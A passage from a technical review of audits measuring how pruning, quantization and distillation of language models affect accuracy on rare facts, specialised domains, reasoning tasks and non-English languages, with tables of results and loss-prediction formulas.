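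Halving the encoder did much more damage than removing decoder layers, raising the error rate by 3.4 points on familiar sources and 3.1 on new ones. The student that nearly matched its teacher had an exact copy of the teacher's encoder, and the two models were similarly robust in tests with added background noise. Part of Distil-Whisper's success on unfamiliar speech therefore comes from leaving the encoder, which processes the sound, uncompressed.

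## Audits of compressed large language models

Researchers who train their own image classifier know which pictures it has seen, so they can test it on pictures from another source. Outsiders can't do the same for most large language models, because developers train them on a large part of the public web and seldom publish the full collection. An auditor can't check whether the training text contained a particular court case or drug name, or how often, and so can rarely be certain that a text is out-of-domain for the model.

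Audits of compressed language models use different stand-ins for unfamiliar data, including subject areas missing from the calibration data, facts that few people look up, and tasks or languages that probably make up a small share of the training text.

### Domains missing from the calibration data

In *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*, Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) pruned five open models, each with 2 to 12 billion weights, to 50% sparsity. They tested them on general commonsense tasks and on legal and biomedical questions. The standard calibration text came from RedPajama, an open reproduction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA models. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five calibration samples.

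| Version | General | Legal | Biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.8% | 55.1% | 60.8% |
| Pruned by weight size | 47.6% | 20.9% | 35.4% |
| SparseGPT, general text | 62.6% | 40.1% | 45.8% |
| SparseGPT, general and legal text mixed | 62.2% | 48.8% | – |
| SparseGPT, general and biomedical text mixed | 63.4% | – | 52.6% |

When calibrated on general text, SparseGPT lowered the model's scores by 5.2 points on general tasks and by 15.0 points on both law and medicine. The drops in law and medicine are also larger in probits (0.38 versus 0.14), so a general loss of skill doesn't explain them.

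The last two rows use a method called MixCal. SparseGPT estimates how sensitive a layer is from the matrix XᵀX, where X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text. MixCal replaces X with a blend of domain and general inputs,

Z = √α · X_domain + √(1 − α) · X_general,

with α = ½. The matrix ZᵀZ then reflects both kinds of text and the overlap between them. This recovered 8.7 of the 15 points lost in law and 6.8 of the 15 lost in medicine, with almost no effect on general accuracy. Simply adding domain text to the calibration sample did much of the work. Williams and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Averaged over the five models, biomedical perplexity was 16.4 with general text, 15.1 with added biomedical text and 14.4 with MixCal.

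After mixed calibration, Llama lost 0.7 points more on law than on general tasks, compared with 9.8 before. For medicine, the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 3.8. Most of the extra loss therefore fell on inputs missing from the calibration data, rather than on inputs unfamiliar to the original model.

Calibration can't be the whole explanation, though. Pruning by weight size, which uses no calibration text, also did more harm in law (34.2 points) and medicine (25.4) than on general tasks (20.2). Compression may damage performance on specialised questions more easily. MixCal also had an advantage, because its domain text came from the training portions of some of the test benchmarks. On subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that supplied no calibration text, MixCal beat SparseGPT by 7.7 points in medicine but only 2.7 in law.

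Quantization depended much less than pruning on the calibration sample. Llama 3.1 8B quantized to 4 bits kept 94.7% of its biomedical accuracy with general calibration text and 96.6% with MixCal. When pruned with general text, it kept 75.3%.

### Common and rare facts

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* that compressed language models lose popular facts before rare ones. This is the opposite of what the pruned ResNet-50 networks suggest, since those lost accuracy mostly on unusual images. The researchers applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to three models of 8 or 9 billion weights and tested the compressed models on about 14,000 questions from PopQA. They used PopQA's view counts for the Wikipedia page of each question's subject to split the questions into equal head (popular), middle and tail (obscure) groups.

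They measured retention, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's. If r_g is the retention of group g and r is the retention over all questions, the relative retention shift is

RS_g = (r_g − r) × 100.

The original Llama model answered 26% of all questions correctly and was about 30 points more accurate on head questions than on the rest, so its accuracy was about 46% on the head and 16% on the other groups. Suppose compression lowers these to 36% and 14%. The head then keeps 78% of its accuracy and the tail 87.5%, compared with 82% for all questions together. The shift, which is the difference from that overall figure, is about −4 points for the head and +5 for the tail.

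On PopQA, the shift was higher for rare facts than for popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The three standard 4-bit methods shifted each group by at most 5.3 points, while pruning two of every four weights or four of every eight shifted rare facts by 22.7 to 39.5 points. Compressed models were still most accurate on popular facts in nearly every setting that left them usable.

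Measuring the loss on a different scale wouldn't reverse this result. A group that starts with lower accuracy and keeps a larger share of it also loses fewer percentage points, and its loss is smaller when measured as a ratio of error rates, in log-odds or in probits. Comparing the shares kept normally exaggerates the harm to questions with low starting accuracy, which makes the result more surprising.

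Guessing could reverse this comparison, however. PopQA accepts any response that contains a correct answer, and its questions cover only 16 kinds of relation. A model can sometimes get an obscure person's occupation right by guessing a common one. Suppose that 12 of every 100 questions in each group can be answered by such guesses, and that the guesses survive compression. In the example above, the model would then have known 34 head facts and lost 10 of them (29%), but known only four tail facts and lost two (50%). The tail would have higher retention even though the model lost a larger share of the tail facts it knew.

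The pattern was weaker on a second question set, Head-to-Tail, where the tail's shift exceeded the head's in 82 of 105 settings. The head kept a smaller share of its accuracy than average in only 49 settings. Another experiment on PopQA showed the expected pattern. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) compressed only a lookup memory attached to two language models, to about one bit per value. With the DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the rarest quarter of subjects and 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. With the Qwen model, it fell most on the second-rarest quarter and again least on the most popular.

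### Obscure trivia and rare words

Finer grades of rarity help show when rare knowledge disappears first. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 trivia questions and used six models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of obscurity. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Accuracy rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

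These models were trained separately, so they show what happens to same-size controls. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał ran the same questions on 55 quantized versions of one model, Qwen3.6 27B. The table combines Li's slopes with the original Qwen model's scores.

| Tier | Example question | Points gained per tenfold increase in size | Qwen3.6 27B before quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
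| 1 | Strait between Sicily and mainland Italy | 7.2 | 99.5% |
| 2 | Saturn's second-largest moon | 14.4 | 97.5% |
| 3 | Composer of the opera "Prince Igor" | 27.5 | 78.5% |
| 4 | Highest mountain in Oceania | 29.7 | 38% |
| 5 | Founding year of the Norwegian Olympic Museum | 22.4 | 10% |
| 6 | Research field of a little-known computer scientist | 7.7 | 3% |
| 7 | Opening year of a small Spanish bridge | 2.2 | 4% |

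Smaller models lose the most accuracy on the middle tiers of facts. Size makes little difference on the first tier, which nearly every model answers correctly, or on the last two, which hardly any open model does. The facts most easily lost are those that a model of a given size can only just store, so a fact that one model retains reliably can be easily lost in another.

Versions of Qwen3.6 with 5 or more bits per weight scored as well as the original. Scores dropped at 3 bits and fell steeply at 2, and Migdał reports that the most obscure tiers lost accuracy first. Accuracy on tiers 5 to 7 was already low before compression, and the models that define tiers 3 and 4 also belong to the Qwen family. Much of the measurable loss is therefore on facts that a Qwen model of this size can barely recall. The 4-bit versions still scored higher than separately trained models with files of the same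 size.

Rare words gave a clearer result, because definitions are hard to guess. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, asked 27 models, each in several quantized versions, to define 429 rare English words. At full precision, the models defined between 62% and 94% of them correctly. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions, although they could usually still put the word into a sentence. One model wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", but a dirge is a funeral song. Models above about 3 billion weights mostly kept their definitions.

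Singh and colleagues used a list of 100 common words as a control. Accuracy fell more on rare words than on common ones in all eight of the smallest models, and the difference was significant in six. They tested the difference in log-odds, so the higher starting accuracy on common words can't explain it.

*Saying, Not Knowing* reports no conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose models were all in the size range where rare words survived. Model size explains the difference only partly, because Wu and colleagues also tested severe pruning, which caused large losses in those models. The measures of familiarity also differ, since *Saying, Not Knowing* uses how often a word occurs in text and PopQA uses how often people look up a subject. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) also found an effect of size. At 4 and 8 bits, its models lost a modest amount of factual recall, and the smaller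 members of each family lost more.

### Multiple choice and reasoning

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) audited compressed models on many tasks and found that they kept factual knowledge much better than reasoning. The next table gives the share of its original accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B kept after compression, averaged over the benchmarks in each area. NVIDIA made Minitron-Width by pruning Llama to half its size and then distilling the original model into the pruned one.

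| Version | Factual multiple choice | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 83.7% | 40.2% | 73.0% |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 85.5% | 47.5% | 88.3% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9% | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8% | 87.4% | 100.0% |
| Minitron-Width | 95.1% | 61.4% | 44.7% |

Part of the gap between MMLU and GSM8K comes from the question format. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions but about 0% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Wanda lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 61.4% to 40.6%, so the model kept 66% of its score but only 43% of its lead over guessing. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%, so it kept 25% of its score. The loss was still larger on reasoning, but adjusting for guessing narrows the gap from 41 percentage points to 18.

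The format can't explain the quantized models' results. GPTQ left MMLU accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 30.2% to 19.8%. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 78% of eight-step problems, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 66%. This would make long tasks fragile even when they are familiar, and school mathematics is common on the web.

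When Von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on mathematics and science questions instead of web text, the pruned Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%, recovering 18 of the 40 points lost. The same change brought no significant gain for quantized models. Von Rad and colleagues also suspect that developers have tuned compression methods to do well on knowledge benchmarks, because researchers usually judge the methods by those benchmarks.

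The factual results apply more to recognising answers than to producing them. On PopQA, where the model must write the answer itself, Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, turned 22% to 35% of correct answers into wrong ones. GPTQ kept 99.9% of Llama's multiple-choice score. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) warns that a pruned model can pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it unaided.

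### Predicting the loss from the amount of compression

*UNICOMP* tested most methods at only one or two strengths. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* fits formulas for how the damage grows as compression gets stronger. It measures damage as the rise in a model's loss on reference answers in mathematics, code and question answering, in nats per token (a token is a word or part of one). A rise of 0.1 nats means the model gives correct tokens about 10% less probability on average.

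For pruning, the predicted rise in loss is

ΔL = A · (s/0.3)^γ,

where s is the sparsity, A is the rise at 30% sparsity, and γ sets how fast the curve bends upward. A depends on the model's size, its amount of training and its loss before pruning, while γ depends only on the task. With invented values of A = 0.2 and γ = 3, the rise is 0.007 nats at 10% sparsity, 0.2 at 30% and 0.47 at 40%.

Under quantization, the loss stays small down to a threshold number of bits and then jumps. With one scale per output channel, the loss was small from 4 bits up and large at 3. With one scale per group of weights, larger groups made the loss worse at 3 bits but hardly changed it at 4 or 5. Because of this jump, the researchers interpolate between measured settings instead of fitting a formula.

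For distillation they predict the student's change in loss relative to the same student before distillation. In mathematics and code it is a · log(1 + E), where E is the number of tokens in the whole training run divided by the number of distinct tokens. A student that sees the same text 12 times has E = 12. Question answering needs a formula with separate terms for the length of training and the amount of distinct text,

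δ = u(a + bu + qv),

where u grows with the logarithm of the first and v with the logarithm of the second.

The table gives the average prediction error, in nats per token, on cases outside the fit. Pythia and OLMo-2 are families of open research models.

| Prediction | Mathematics | Code | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning, new Pythia models | 0.073 | 0.104 | no shared curve |
| Pruning, new OLMo-2 models (formula refitted) | 0.017 | 0.020 | no shared curve |
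| Quantization, new group sizes | 0.065 | 0.116 | 0.458 |
| Distillation, new training sets, 270-million-weight student | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.515 |
| Distillation, new training sets, 1-billion-weight student | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.463 |

The formulas are most accurate near the data they were fitted to. Values fitted on Pythia gave errors of 0.4 to 1.9 nats when applied to OLMo-2 without refitting, and predictions outside the tested range of sparsity were off by 0.6 to 4.5 nats. Pruning sometimes lowered the loss on question answering and sometimes raised it, so no single curve fits.

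The researchers also scored the distilled students on new questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, the source of the original question-answering test, and on two other collections, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. Students did worse on all three when they had trained repeatedly on a small amount of text, and did better as the amount of distinct text grew. But with the same total amount of training, distillation improved on the starting student only on 2WikiMultihopQA. Because this comparison is with the student before distillation, it doesn't give the excess-error difference between student and teacher.

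### Languages other than English

Some of the largest gaps between familiar and less familiar text are between languages. *The Benchmark Illusion* reports that pruning Qwen3-8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda lowered its accuracy on open questions by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. In *Towards Inclusive NLP* (2025), pruning 40% of the weights of BLOOMZ-7.1B, a multilingual model, lowered accuracy by 3.1% in English, 4.8% in Arabic and 7.9% in Kannada, an Indian language with little web text. Rounding to 8 bits changed accuracy by less than 0.3%.

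*Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) found that coarser rounding, to 3 bits, raised perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English, in models with fewer than 4 billion weights. A small correction for each language closed 70% to 83% of the perplexity gap for languages in non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the gap in accuracy on exam questions. Perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost or regained.

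Other audits found little difference between languages. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared the losses in English and other languages for 40 combinations of task and compressed model. The losses differed significantly in only nine, and eight of those involved the same task, writing domain descriptions. A model could fail that task by leaving the opening untranslated, which cannot happen in English. In the other tasks, the average gap was at most 2.7 points.

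Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression favours English, but their multilingual score gives half its weight to BBQ, a test of social bias. Comparing MMLU with its translated version, Global-MMLU-Lite, which averages 14 languages, is more direct. These are the shares of accuracy that Llama 3.1 8B kept, calculated from the published scores:

| Version | MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite |
|---|---|---|
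| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 66.1% | 72.6% |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100.0% | 88.1% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Minitron-Width | 94.5% | 75.9% |

Pruning hurt performance slightly more on the English exam than on the multilingual one, while quantization and distillation hurt it more on the multilingual exam. Von Rad and colleagues also found that languages with little training text did not consistently lose more performance than languages with plenty. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that compression does more harm to languages that are rare in the training data.

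The calibration language explains some of the differences. In *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), calibrating on other languages or a mixture lowered perplexity by up to 3.52 compared with English alone. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that English text made the late layers of three models look less important than Hindi, Marathi or Tamil text did, so pruning removed different layers. With two blocks of layers removed from a Llama model, a balanced calibration sample improved results for Hindi and Marathi but sharply worsened them for Tamil.

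### Unfamiliar or merely difficult

Questions about rare facts are usually also hard, and the model is often less sure of its answers to them. When the margin between the top answers is small, for whatever reason, rounding the weights can change which one the model gives.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) tried to measure how well known a fact is without using the compressed model. For each of four models with activations rounded to 4 bits, it counted how many of the other three, at full precision, could answer each question. Under its best setting, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58. The models were least likely to lose answers that all three others knew. The researchers point out that a question other models can't answer may also be one this model was unsure of, so a low count could simply reflect low confidence.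 Random noise as strong as the rounding error did at least as much damage, which suggests that weakly held facts are vulnerable to any disturbance.

The robustness score in *UNICOMP*, which combines noisy inputs with out-of-distribution data, is the closest to a direct test of shifted data. Pruned Llama models kept 84% and 93% of this score, compared with 84% and 86% of their factual knowledge score. Quantized versions kept at least 97% of the robustness score. The two distilled versions kept 84% and 79% of it, well below the 92% and 95% they kept for factual knowledge. Because the two tests differ and have different starting scores, this gap is weak evidence of extra harm from distillation.

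Models with public training text, such as Pythia and OLMo-2, would allow a better experiment. An auditor could count how often each fact appears in that text, then compare common and rare facts that the uncompressed model answered with equal margins. If compression still erased more of the rare facts, low confidence before compression couldn't explain the difference.
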